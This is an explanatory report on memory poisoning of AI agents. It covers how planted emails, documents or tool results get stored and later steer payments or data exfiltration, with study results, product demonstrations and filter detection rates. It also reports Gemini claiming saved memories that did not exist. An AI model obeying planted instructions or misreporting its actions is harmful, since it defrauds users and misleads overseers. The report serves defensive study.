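# Checking stored context and outputs in AI agents that read external content

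## How agents read, store and act on outside content

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the model's output can search a mailbox, edit a file or make a payment. Much of an agent's work involves external content, meaning anything it reads that neither its user nor its operator (the organisation that set it up) wrote, such as web pages, incoming emails, shared files and tool results. Many agents also store part of what they read and use it again days or weeks later, often without human supervision. An outsider who gets a false statement into that store can affect a payment or a message long after the agent read the email that contained it. Developers can check the stored text, and they can check the agent's output before it takes effect.

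For example, a bookkeeping agent at a small company might read the accounts mailbox, match invoices to orders and pay them when they fall due. In March, someone emails in the name of a supplier, a printing firm, to say that the firm has changed banks and to give a new account number. The agent stores the number. When an invoice from the firm falls due in April, the agent pays it into the new account.

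If the printer really has changed banks, an agent that ignores the email will send money to a closed account. If the email is forged, the new account belongs to the fraudster who wrote it. The real and forged emails can match word for word except for the account number, so reading the email more carefully won't help much in establishing who sent it or who owns the account. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a closely related case in which an AI assistant declares a supplier payment safe after a poisoned memory entry has influenced its check, and a finance employee then approves the fraudulent payment.

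### The agent loop

At each step, the program gives the model a text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open message 214" or "pay this amount to this account". The model cannot run the call itself, so the program runs it, adds the result to the text and passes the text back to the model for the next step. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops the loop.

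A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment or sending data to someone, but not opening a message. In conventional software, a programmer fixes in advance which step can follow which. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats from the software security body OWASP, points out that in an agent the language model decides the control flow. Text that enters the loop can therefore change what the program does next, as well as what it displays.

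A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. Apart from what the model learned in training, everything that bears on a step has to be in that window. Windows have grown a great deal. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it automatically carries over to later sessions. To keep the printer's account number from March to April, some part of the system has to write it down.

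### Kinds of context store

A context store is anything that keeps text for the agent to use later, and each item in it is an entry. Companies often start with a document index. The system cuts contracts, emails and manuals into passages and computes a list of numbers for each one, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the system finds the closest passages and copies them into the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If an automatic job fills the index, the printer's email can end up there without any model having assessed it.

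Agents that write their own long-term memory keep other kinds of entry. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the printer's account number. Experience memory holds past actions and their results, such as "paid the March invoice by bank transfer, no errors". Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most damaging place for a false entry because it directly controls what the agent does. Many systems also keep compaction summaries, which condense a long stretch of work once the full record no longer fits in the context window.

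These kinds overlap. A fact and a procedure can both be plain text, as Lin and colleagues note, and they differ in how the system uses the text after loading it. That use affects an entry's authority, meaning what it is allowed to cause, which is separate from whether it is true. An auditor can compare a text entry with the email it came from, but some newer stores do not hold readable text. Lin and colleagues describe a system that folds each update into a matrix of numbers, where correcting a single fact first requires evidence of which updates produced it.

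Where the system loads an entry also matters. Coding agents keep configuration files and "hooks", scripts that run automatically at set moments, and these can shape later sessions as much as any memory file. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. If a developer cloned a repository and approved a routine installation, malicious content could enter the agent's persistent memory and global hooks. Claude Code then loaded that memory into the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, and the influence lasted across projects and reboots. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt. This limited the route Cisco had found, but the agent still had a memory.

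### Retrieving, acting and writing

Dash and colleagues describe a memory system with three components: a store, a write function that updates the store from the current context, and a retrieval function that returns some of the entries in response to a query. The agent uses these in a cycle. When the April invoice arrives, the system retrieves the entry with the new account number and places it in the context window. The model produces a payment call with that number, and the program runs it. The system may then write a new entry recording a successful payment to the new account. In the forged version, the store would then hold two entries supporting the fraudster's account, the second written by the agent itself.

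Agents retrieve stored memory in different ways. Dash and colleagues studied two agents, the personal assistant OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes copies a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so an entry is present even when it is irrelevant to the new task.

Dash and colleagues identify four channels for writing entries and distinguish them by what triggers the write and what determines the entry's content.

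The simplest trigger for storing information is an explicit instruction. The user types "note the printer's new account number", and the agent stores it. The problem is that an instruction inside a document can trigger the same kind of write.

Under a standing policy, an agent stores content without being asked. The system prompt contains a general rule, typically to save whatever is relevant or important, and the model applies it to everything that comes in. An email about a supplier's change of bank is relevant to bookkeeping, so a bookkeeping agent would store it even if the email contained no instruction to do so, and would store a forged one for the same reason.

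A system event, such as a full context window or the end of a session, triggers compaction. The model then follows a prompt to summarise the material, and the summary is stored. Hermes compacts memory at 2,200 characters, which is less than a printed page. The prompts usually do not require the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart, so a summary can place a line from an email next to a line from the user.

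In the fourth channel, the agent saves the steps of a finished task as a procedure for reuse. It does this when the task involved a new sequence of steps, a recovery from an error, or a correction by the user. A procedure for paying the printer might then include the account number in one of its steps. Hermes has this channel, but OpenClaw does not. If the user asks the agent to save the procedure, Dash and colleagues count the write as an explicit instruction because the request started it.

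An explicit instruction fixes the stored words in advance, but in the other three channels the model selects or paraphrases what it stores. Dash and colleagues also find that agents typically have no check between deciding to write an entry and storing it.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. The system prompt, the user's request, the printer's email and the retrieved entries are all in that sequence. Special markers separate these parts, but the markers are tokens too, and training makes a model likely to respect them without guaranteeing it. Language models lack a safeguard that databases have. A programmer can write a database query with a slot for a customer's name, and the database will treat anything in that slot as a name, even if it looks like a command.

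In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text into external content, and the model treats that text as instructions. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent, which comes across the text in the course of its work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described such attacks on real applications, and Dash and colleagues cite it on the missing boundary between instructions and data. The attack is worthwhile because the agent has permissions that the attacker lacks, such as permission to pay money out of a company's account. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker gets to use its powers on the attacker's behalf.

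The forged bank email needs no prompt injection, because it can be an ordinary business message that states something false. This still counts as memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store false or harmful content that affects later sessions, with or without hidden instructions. A defence against injected instructions may therefore do nothing against a forged invoice detail.

### What the attacker can do

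Claims about attacks and defences depend on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Dash and colleagues use a threat model in which the attacker controls only some of the external content the agent will read. The attacker cannot read or edit the store, change the system prompt, send messages as the user or watch the model's intermediate steps, and does not know which model the agent runs on. The fraudster who wrote the forged email fits this description well, because anyone can write to an accounts mailbox without a login.

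Other work assumes more access, or different access. In the studies that Lin and colleagues survey, one attacker can place documents directly in the collection the agent searches, another can only send queries as an ordinary user would, and a third can only alter a web page that the agent happens to visit. OWASP includes stores shared by several users, where one customer could plant a false refund policy that the agent then applies to everyone. Success rates from such different settings aren't comparable enough to rank together. Assuming that the attacker knows little also favours the defender. Tests with adaptive attacks drop this assumption and let the attacker design the attack around the defence.

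### Two rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, so its meaning depends on the goal. Tests of prompt injection usually measure whether the planted text takes over the agent's behaviour in the same session. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if a second language model judges that the harmful content, or a paraphrase of it, is in the agent's memory. They separately measure how often a successful write affects the agent's behaviour in a later session. For one class of attack on OpenClaw, 67.89% of attempts got into memory, but only 13.79% of those writes affected the later session, or about 9% of all attempts. Neither figure measures financial loss, since a reply that merely repeats the false content also counts as an effect.

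The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a check wrongly flags. Suppose the accounts mailbox receives 10,000 harmless messages a month and one forgery. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% will raise about a hundred false alarms and at most one correct alarm. Some of the false alarms will delay payments to suppliers who really have changed banks.

### Validation, verification and the OWASP names

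Output validation tests a model's output against stated rules before anything acts on it. For the April payment, a program might confirm that the account number has the right length and valid check digits, that the amount matches the invoice and that the supplier is on the approved list. A payment to the fraudster's account passes all of these tests because the account is real. Verification checks a claim against an independent source. For example, an employee could call the printer on a number the company had on file before the email came and ask whether the account number is correct.

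OWASP's ranked lists of security risks cover both poisoned context and mishandled output. "Memory & Context Poisoning" is ASI06 in the list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. This category is broader than memory poisoning in the sense above because it includes false content in the current context window as well as in lasting stores. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the output risk as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before other components receive it, and treats excessive reliance on the output's accuracy as a separate problem. For example, it is an output-handling fault if a payment program accepts a malformed account number, but a verification fault if the number is well-formed and belongs to a thief. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition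 of its list for language-model applications in August, so the number LLM05 is out of date. Improper output handling is now last in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and prompt injection is still first.

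## How one document can change later sessions

The forged bank email from March affects the April payment only if it passes three stages: the agent writes the new account number to its context store, the system retrieves that entry when the invoice falls due, and the model uses the number in a payment call. External content has a delayed influence on an agent when it passes all three stages and the model uses it in a session after the one in which the agent read it.

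Delayed influence is broader than memory poisoning, because a genuine email about a change of bank goes through the same stages, and the company would want it to. An ordinary prompt injection takes effect while the planted text is still in the context window, so the text doesn't have to be stored or retrieved. Tampering with a model's training data can also have late effects, but it changes the model itself. Delayed influence leaves the model unchanged and ends once every entry that carries it is gone.

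*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) defines the attack "sleeper memory poisoning" by these three conditions and reports how often planted content met each one. Separating these stages helps defenders because a system that stores almost everything may still retrieve little of it, and a model may ignore what the system retrieves.

### Write, retrieval and use rates

Pulipaka and colleagues assembled 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory an attacker might want an assistant to store. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court filings, patents and program code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about opinions, preferences or personal facts that would influence a conversation. In the other 200, it was about an agent's actions, such as sending backups to an outside server or loosening a security rule.

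For each pair, the researchers added an attack text to the document, gave the document to an assistant with an ordinary question about it, and checked whether the store then contained a memory with the attacker's meaning. They had tuned the attack automatically, and it could be reused across documents and false memories. The attacker has about as little access as in Dash and colleagues' threat model.

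The May 2026 study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Newer models have since succeeded them. The study tested each model with two memory setups. In one, the model calls a tool to save memories, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep, as in the open-source system Mem0.

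The later stages needed a separate experiment because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote too few of the false memories for the researchers to measure what it did with them afterwards. They put 400 false memories into stores themselves, paraphrased as a model would have saved them, and mixed them with harmless ones. Then they opened new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false memory, and half were unrelated. The sessions testing agent actions took place in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw. A language model judged whether the agent had done, or tried to do, what the attacker wanted.

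These are the rates for agent actions, in per cent:

| Model | Written, model saves its own memory | Written, separate manager | Retrieved by a manager, related / unrelated task | Used once in context, related / unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 98 / 13 | 83 / 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 96 / 13 | 79 / 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 94 / 14 | 60 / 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 95 / 13 | 89 / 17 |
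| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 95 / 18 | 82 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 95 / 15 | 80 / 11 |

Write rates were mostly higher for the 500 conversational memories. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of them when it saved its own memories, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%.

A separate manager lowers the write rate because the answering model first has to include the planted content in its reply, and the manager then has to judge it worth keeping. Swapping only the model that ran the manager changed the write rate by a factor of 2.6.

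The set-up around the model had an even larger effect. On a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-5.5 stored 97% of the false memories in a set-up that imitated ChatGPT's and 3% in one that imitated Claude's, which has a different system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 77% in the ChatGPT-style set-up and 36% in the Claude-style one. Some of Claude's resistance therefore comes from the software around it, and all of these write rates depend on the set-up as well as the model.

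Write rates also depend on the attack. The tuned attack got 91.5% of the agent-action memories into GPT-5.5's store, while an older attack that the researchers ran for comparison got 2.5% in. A low write rate in another test may just mean that the testers used a weak attack. All of these figures are for assistants without added defences. The defences that the study tried worked on some models and did little on others.

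The models differed in whether the user would find out about a failed attack. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored nothing in the agent-action tests, it openly refused in 61% of cases, and in the examples the study reproduces, it told the user about the suspicious text. GPT-5.5 openly refused in 2% of such cases and otherwise almost always answered the question as if the planted text weren't there. Its users would have been safe in that session but wouldn't have learned that the document was hostile.

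### Multiplying the rates

For a single planted document and a single later session, the chance that the attack works from start to finish is

end-to-end rate = write rate × retrieval rate × use rate

where the retrieval rate counts only memories that reached the store, and the use rate counts only memories that reached the context window. Take GPT-5.5 with a separate memory manager, an agent action and a related later task. The product is 0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 35%. The 9% given earlier for Dash and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw comes from the same kind of multiplication.

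The formula is exact if each rate comes from the cases that passed the previous stage. The 35% doesn't meet that condition, because the retrieval and use rates come from memories that the researchers placed in the store, including some that GPT-5.5 would never have written. Multiplying the rates therefore assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a memory's success at one stage is unrelated to its chances at the next. One reason to doubt this is that, among the agent actions, GPT-5.5 was least likely to store instructions to send out private data but most likely to follow them once they were in memory.

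In an appendix, Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same attacks through all the stages. In tests of GPT-5.5 with agent actions and related tasks, 79% of the false memories reached the store, the manager retrieved 98.7% of those, and the agent used 83.3% of the retrieved memories. Overall, the agent used 65% of the false memories, almost twice the 35% implied by the separate rates.

Most of the gap comes from the write rate, which was 79% in these runs and 46.5% in the earlier ones. The 79% is closer to the 91.5% for a model that saves its own memories, so the two end-to-end figures aren't directly comparable. Multiplying the 46.5% write rate by the other two rates from the appendix gives about 38%. The assumption of independence therefore changes the result by around three percentage points here, compared with nearly thirty for the different write condition.

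For the other models in the appendix, the end-to-end rates on related agent tasks were 66% for Kimi K2.6, 63% for GPT-5.4, 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude figure is based on three memories out of a hundred. All three led to the attacker's action, but three cases are too few to show much about how Claude handles a false memory once it has one.

### Related and unrelated tasks

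On unrelated tasks, the end-to-end rates for agent actions fell to between 0% and 5%. The manager rarely retrieved the false memory for an unrelated request, and when the memory was in the context window anyway, the agents mostly didn't act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call contextual assimilation. A false memory that resembles a preference or workflow rule for the current task looks like background that models learn to take into account, so the agent can follow it while still doing what the user asked.

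How much this protects the user depends on the retrieval method. The manager in these tests was a language model that selected relevant memories. Many systems instead return a fixed number of the closest matches, even if those matches are poor. When the researchers retrieved the top five matches from stores of 40 to 60 memories, the false agent-action memories came back for 98% to 99% of unrelated tasks. They estimate that this method would raise the end-to-end rate on unrelated tasks from 2% to 10% for GPT-5.5 and from 5% to 27.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

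Selective retrieval gives the bookkeeping company little protection. A request to pay the printer is very closely related to an entry on the printer's bank account, so a good retrieval system would find the entry.

The study's attacks contained instructions, which the forged email doesn't need. In a small side test on 30 pairs, Pulipaka and colleagues varied the planted text. GPT-5.4 stored 97.5% of the false memories when the text included an instruction to save them, and 8.3% when it only mentioned the information. For Kimi K2.6, the rates were 95.8% and 3.3%. The test covered only general assistants with a memory for facts about their user, so the low rates may not apply to a bookkeeping agent. If that agent has a standing policy of keeping supplier details, the policy is already a reason to store a new account number.

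### One planted text over many tasks

An entry can stay in a store for months and come up in many sessions, so measuring only one later session misses part of the damage. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that follows one planted text through a long series of tasks. Each of its 155 trajectories is a sequence of 3 to 60 sessions that share one memory. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing test suite for agents, and cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from a single domain. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversations.

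The researchers added the planted text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue working. In banking, the attacker's objective was to get the agent to send $10 to a particular account. The researchers counted a later task as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's objective during that task. They excluded the session with the planted text, so any effect had to come through memory.

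They compared five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps notes on each session and links them to one another. Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people, things and relations. Letta has a small core memory that is always in view, plus archives that it searches. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links such facts to the full episodes they came from. The table gives the results for single-domain trajectories with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent, after the researchers had tuned the planted text to each memory system:

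| Memory system | Runs in which planted content was stored | Later tasks with planted content in context | Share of those tasks affected | Share of all later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 |

Before tuning, the planted text affected between 8% and 21% of later tasks.

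Graphiti stored the planted text every time but had the lowest share of affected tasks. It keeps whole episodes, but its search returns only the relations it has extracted from them. In one banking run the researchers examined, the store held the planted text word for word but the search results omitted it, so inspecting the store would have revealed an attack that wasn't reaching the agent.

The tuned text succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read it. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's objective in 19% of first sessions and 44% of later tasks, and the rate was also higher in later tasks for the other four systems. A test that stops at the end of the first session would therefore miss most of the effect. Without tuning, the rate was higher in the first session than afterwards.

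The average share of tasks affected hides how unevenly the attacks were spread across runs. With Letta and the untuned text, 15% of later tasks were affected. If each task had carried an independent 15% chance, roughly two runs in three would have had at least one attack, given their lengths, but only one in six did. Because tasks in a run shared memory, a few runs were affected repeatedly while most had no attacks at all. An operator who checks a handful of sessions from different agents could easily miss the problem.

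### Persistence and propagation

Planted content can turn up in a later session in two ways. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the system retrieves an entry from the original write. Propagation happens when later writes create more entries containing the planted content, or when the system rewrites a harmless entry to include it. In the bookkeeping example, the March entry with the new account number persists until April. Once the agent has paid the invoice and recorded a successful payment to that account, the content has also propagated.

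With A-MEM and the tuned text, 37% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content got it only from original entries, 13% only from later entries, and 50% from both. With Letta, under 1% got it only from later entries, but 53% got it from both. Tuning increased propagation in every system.

These figures probably understate what happens in some real systems. The benchmark leaves retrieved entries out of the record it saves after each session, so that old memories aren't copied directly into new ones. The new entries in the test had to come from the agent's own actions and replies, or from the system's consolidation of its store. An agent that saves its whole context window could also copy retrieved entries directly into new ones.

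Propagation makes clean-up harder. Deleting only A-MEM's original entries at the time of these later sessions would still have left 63% of the sessions receiving planted content. Yang and colleagues also suggest that propagation strengthens the attack, because several entries that agree can make an instruction look like an established practice. They base this on a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since an agent that follows a planted instruction produces a record of doing so, which goes into the store. Separating the two explanations would require varying only the number of copies.

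### Why retrieval often changes nothing

With the untuned text, at most about a quarter of any memory system's retrievals led to the attacker's action, and for Mem0 the rate was 14%. Pulipaka and colleagues found much higher rates, 60% to 89%, for agent actions on related tasks. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, since they chose related ones on purpose, while MemoryDojo uses whatever comes next in the agent's work.

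In the mixed trajectories, relevance strongly affected whether the agent acted on the planted content. When A-MEM retrieved that content during a task in the domain the attacker had targeted, the agent acted on it 27% of the time, compared with 5% in other domains. A memory about sending money may come up while the agent is comparing rental cars, but the agent has little reason to send money during that task.

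The retrieved entry may also be damaged. Yang and colleagues count a retrieval even if only part of the planted meaning is left, so some retrieved entries may no longer contain anything an agent could follow. Models also differ a great deal in what they do with the same content. With Letta and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, planted content was in the context window for every later task, and the agent acted on it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the content was in the context window for only 72% of tasks, but the agent acted on it in 64% of those.

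A low use rate isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can raise it by tuning the planted text. In the runs with Letta, tuning raised the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action from 24% to 64%, while the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%. The tuned text also worked on three other models, though less consistently.

### The effect of a long history

Most tests of memory poisoning start with an empty or nearly empty store, which favours the attacker. In the last 31 trajectories, the researchers filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, or roughly 500 messages, before running the mixed tasks. The share of later tasks affected fell for every system, from 8.2% to 4.7% for A-MEM, from 8.4% to 5.3% for Memora and from 14.3% to zero for Letta.

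The planted text reached the store about as often as before, but then it had to compete with more stored content for retrieval. A-MEM retrieved planted content for 70% of later tasks without the history and 38% with it. Once retrieved, the content affected the task about 12% of the time in both cases. Letta's drop has a different cause. Yang and colleagues guess that the existing memories kept the planted text from being promoted to the core memory, which Letta always shows the model. Letta's share of affected tasks also fell the most when the researchers planted the text halfway through a single-domain trajectory, to 7% from 46%. Mem0's share rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

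Even when a small share of tasks is affected, many runs can include at least one affected task. With the long history, 45% of runs that used Memora had at least one, compared with 60% of runs without it. For a company that could lose a large payment, the chance of at least one bad transfer matters more than the average share of tasks affected.

This protection may also not carry over to the forged email. The added history consisted of general conversations, such as ones about what to watch on television. A bookkeeping agent may have thousands of entries, but only a few will concern this printer's bank account, and the search has to choose from those few.

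### Demonstrations on real products

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing stage by hand on the public websites of four assistants. They used 25 cases for each, chosen from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 cases, Claude in 24, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Because of how the cases were chosen, these counts don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. The test checked the researchers' laboratory copy of each product and didn't cover whether the assistants later retrieved or used the false memories. Gemini sometimes reported that it had saved a memory when none appeared in the user's list.

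An earlier demonstration did change Gemini's answers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described it in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini generally wouldn't call its memory tool while it was processing an untrusted document, so Rehberger used a document that contained instructions to save false facts about the user after the user's next reply. Gemini took that reply as the user's permission and stored several of them. It later gave a false age when asked.

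The attack works only if a user uploads the document and then continues the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low, but Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes a demonstration by researchers, although its headline suggests a crime.

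A test on Bedrock Agents, Amazon's platform for building agents, went further because the agent took a harmful action in a later session. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a travel assistant that the team built with the platform's memory switched on. A user gives the assistant a link to a malicious page. Nothing odd happens in that conversation, but the system's end-of-session summary includes the attacker's instruction. When the user returns several days later to book a trip, the assistant makes the booking and silently sends the details to an outside server.

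This demonstration includes all three stages and a consequential action. Unit 42's researchers had left Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon said customers can easily prevent the attack by switching the filter on with its policy against prompt attacks, and the researchers agree that this and another built-in protection can stop the attack they showed. They don't give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible in a minimally protected system, but not how often it would work.

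In MemoryTrap, the Claude Code flaw mentioned earlier, a script that ran during the installation of a software package wrote the malicious instructions into the agent's memory file, according to daily.dev's summary of a report from the news site Dark Reading. The model didn't save the instructions from a document it had read, so checks on what an agent reads or decides to write would not have caught this step. The file then went into the system prompt automatically.

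Cisco found that the poisoned memory made the agent give developers insecure guidance. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes how a single poisoned memory object can spread to other users and to subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of a job. In MemoryDojo, the planted content stayed within one agent's store. Cisco's researchers found the flaw themselves and worked on it with Anthropic, which fixed it in version 2.1.50, so MemoryTrap belongs with the demonstrations.

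### Attempts in the wild and evidence of harm

The clearest evidence that outsiders try to plant memories in strangers' AI assistants comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a favourable memory of the company. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The links were often behind buttons for summarising a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools for making such links were available online.

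The text in these links arrives where the user normally types. Letting only the user's own message authorise a write would be a sensible response to a malicious document, but it won't stop text from a link unless the system can distinguish that text from what the user typed.

Microsoft provides good evidence of the attempts but little evidence of their effects. It doesn't report how many users clicked or how many memories the assistants stored. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The article's most alarming stories, about a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions and a small business that fails, are hypothetical.

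Criminals may also be interested in these attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on TrapDoor, a cryptocurrency-stealing program that attackers hid in 34 software packages. They list the report among recent warnings about persistent memory, but they don't link any theft to a poisoned memory entry.

Neither the demonstrations nor Microsoft's findings identify anyone who lost money or data because of something stored in an agent's memory. This is limited evidence of safety, because such losses are hard to recognise. Microsoft points out that users may not notice biased advice from an assistant and wouldn't know where to look if they did. At the bookkeeping company, the bank statement would show that the April payment went to a new account. To connect the payment with the March email, an investigator would need a log of the entries in the context window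 when the model produced the payment call, and a way to trace those entries back to the email after the system had summarised or rewritten them.

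## What content screening can and cannot detect

Content screening is meant to stop planted content before it causes harm, such as a bad payment, rather than trace the harm to its source afterward. A program reads each text when it arrives, or just before the agent stores it, and decides from the text alone whether to let it through. The program may be a small classifier trained on examples of attacks, or a second language model prompted to look for them. Most of these filters were built to find prompt injections, and how well they work against memory poisoning depends on what the attacker has planted.

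### Instructions, false facts and false precedents

An attacker who wants the April payment could plant an instruction that tells the agent to remember a new account for the printer. A filter can look for such an instruction because the text addresses the agent instead of the company's staff and mentions the agent's memory, which suppliers rarely do.

A false fact, such as the new account number in the forged email, lacks these features. A filter might catch a clumsily written forgery, but not a copy of a real notice with only the number changed.

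A false precedent is an invented record of past success, such as a note that the agent paid the printer's last three invoices into the new account without trouble. An agent that learns from experience may store the note and pay the next invoice into that account. A filter has slightly more evidence to use against a false precedent than against a false fact, because records of the agent's own work don't normally arrive by email. But a bookkeeping agent also reads shared spreadsheets of past payments, where an invented row looks like a real one. The company can still check its bank statements to see whether the payments happened.

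Dash and colleagues call planted content "strong-signal" if the raw text contains explicit markers that a classifier could detect, and "weak-signal" if it doesn't. False facts and false precedents are weak-signal.

### Write rates in MPBench

MPBench is the benchmark behind the OpenClaw and Hermes figures given earlier. It has 3,240 attack cases in seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and file handling, and 2,997 harmless examples for measuring false alarms. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often planted content got into memory and how often a successful write affected a later session, in per cent:

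| Planted content | Signal | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, then used | Hermes, written | Hermes, then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remember something | Strong | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Instruction that waits for the user's next reply | Strong | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | Strong | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| False fact | Weak | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
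| False precedent | Weak | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

Hermes stored planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute this to Hermes's looser policy on what to keep and its low threshold for compaction. Hermes also loads its memory into every session, which helps explain why stored content affected its later sessions much more often.

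The gap is widest for false facts, which an agent stores only if its standing policy covers them. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 27% of the false facts planted on Hermes affected a later session, compared with 0.5% on OpenClaw.

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. The results fit that explanation, but the two agents differ in several ways, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference matters. A cleaner test would change only the storage policy of a single agent. In the email, Slack and browsing cases, the researchers labelled the planted text as external data and told the agent not to trust it. An agent that fetches its own mail may get no such label, so the rates could be higher in practice.

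### Detection rates

Dash and colleagues ran four existing defences against prompt injection on the same material. PIGuard is a small trained classifier, and DataFilter is a Llama model trained for the same job. CommandSans removes instructions from incoming text, and PromptArmor asks a language model with 70 billion parameters to look for injections. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. The rates are in per cent:

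| Detector | Strong-signal content caught | Weak-signal content caught | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| CommandSans, adapted | 72.8 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

PromptArmor was the best of the four, but it caught only 43% of the weak-signal content, compared with 84% of the strong-signal content. Its false positive rate is 1%, as in the earlier mailbox example, and it would more likely than not miss the one forged email there. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as poisoned ones.

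Dash and colleagues think the weakness on weak-signal content is structural, because adapting PromptArmor didn't help. But retraining PIGuard raised its detection of weak-signal content from 18% to 47%, so some of that content must have features a classifier can learn. The false fact Dash and colleagues print as an example is a network guide that says re-entering a password at an outside web address is standard procedure. A reader could find that suspicious without knowing anything about the network. The forged bank email gives less reason for suspicion, so 43% is probably too optimistic for it.

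A filter like PromptArmor would be worth having, but it would also give attackers a reason to switch to content it detects poorly. Suppose that PromptArmor screens everything the two agents read, that its average detection rates apply to each type of attack, and that whether it detects an attack is independent of whether the agent would store it. About 18% of false precedents would then get past the filter and into memory on OpenClaw, and 42% on Hermes. For any strong-signal attack, the share would be at most 11% on OpenClaw and 13% on Hermes.

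### Plain false statements

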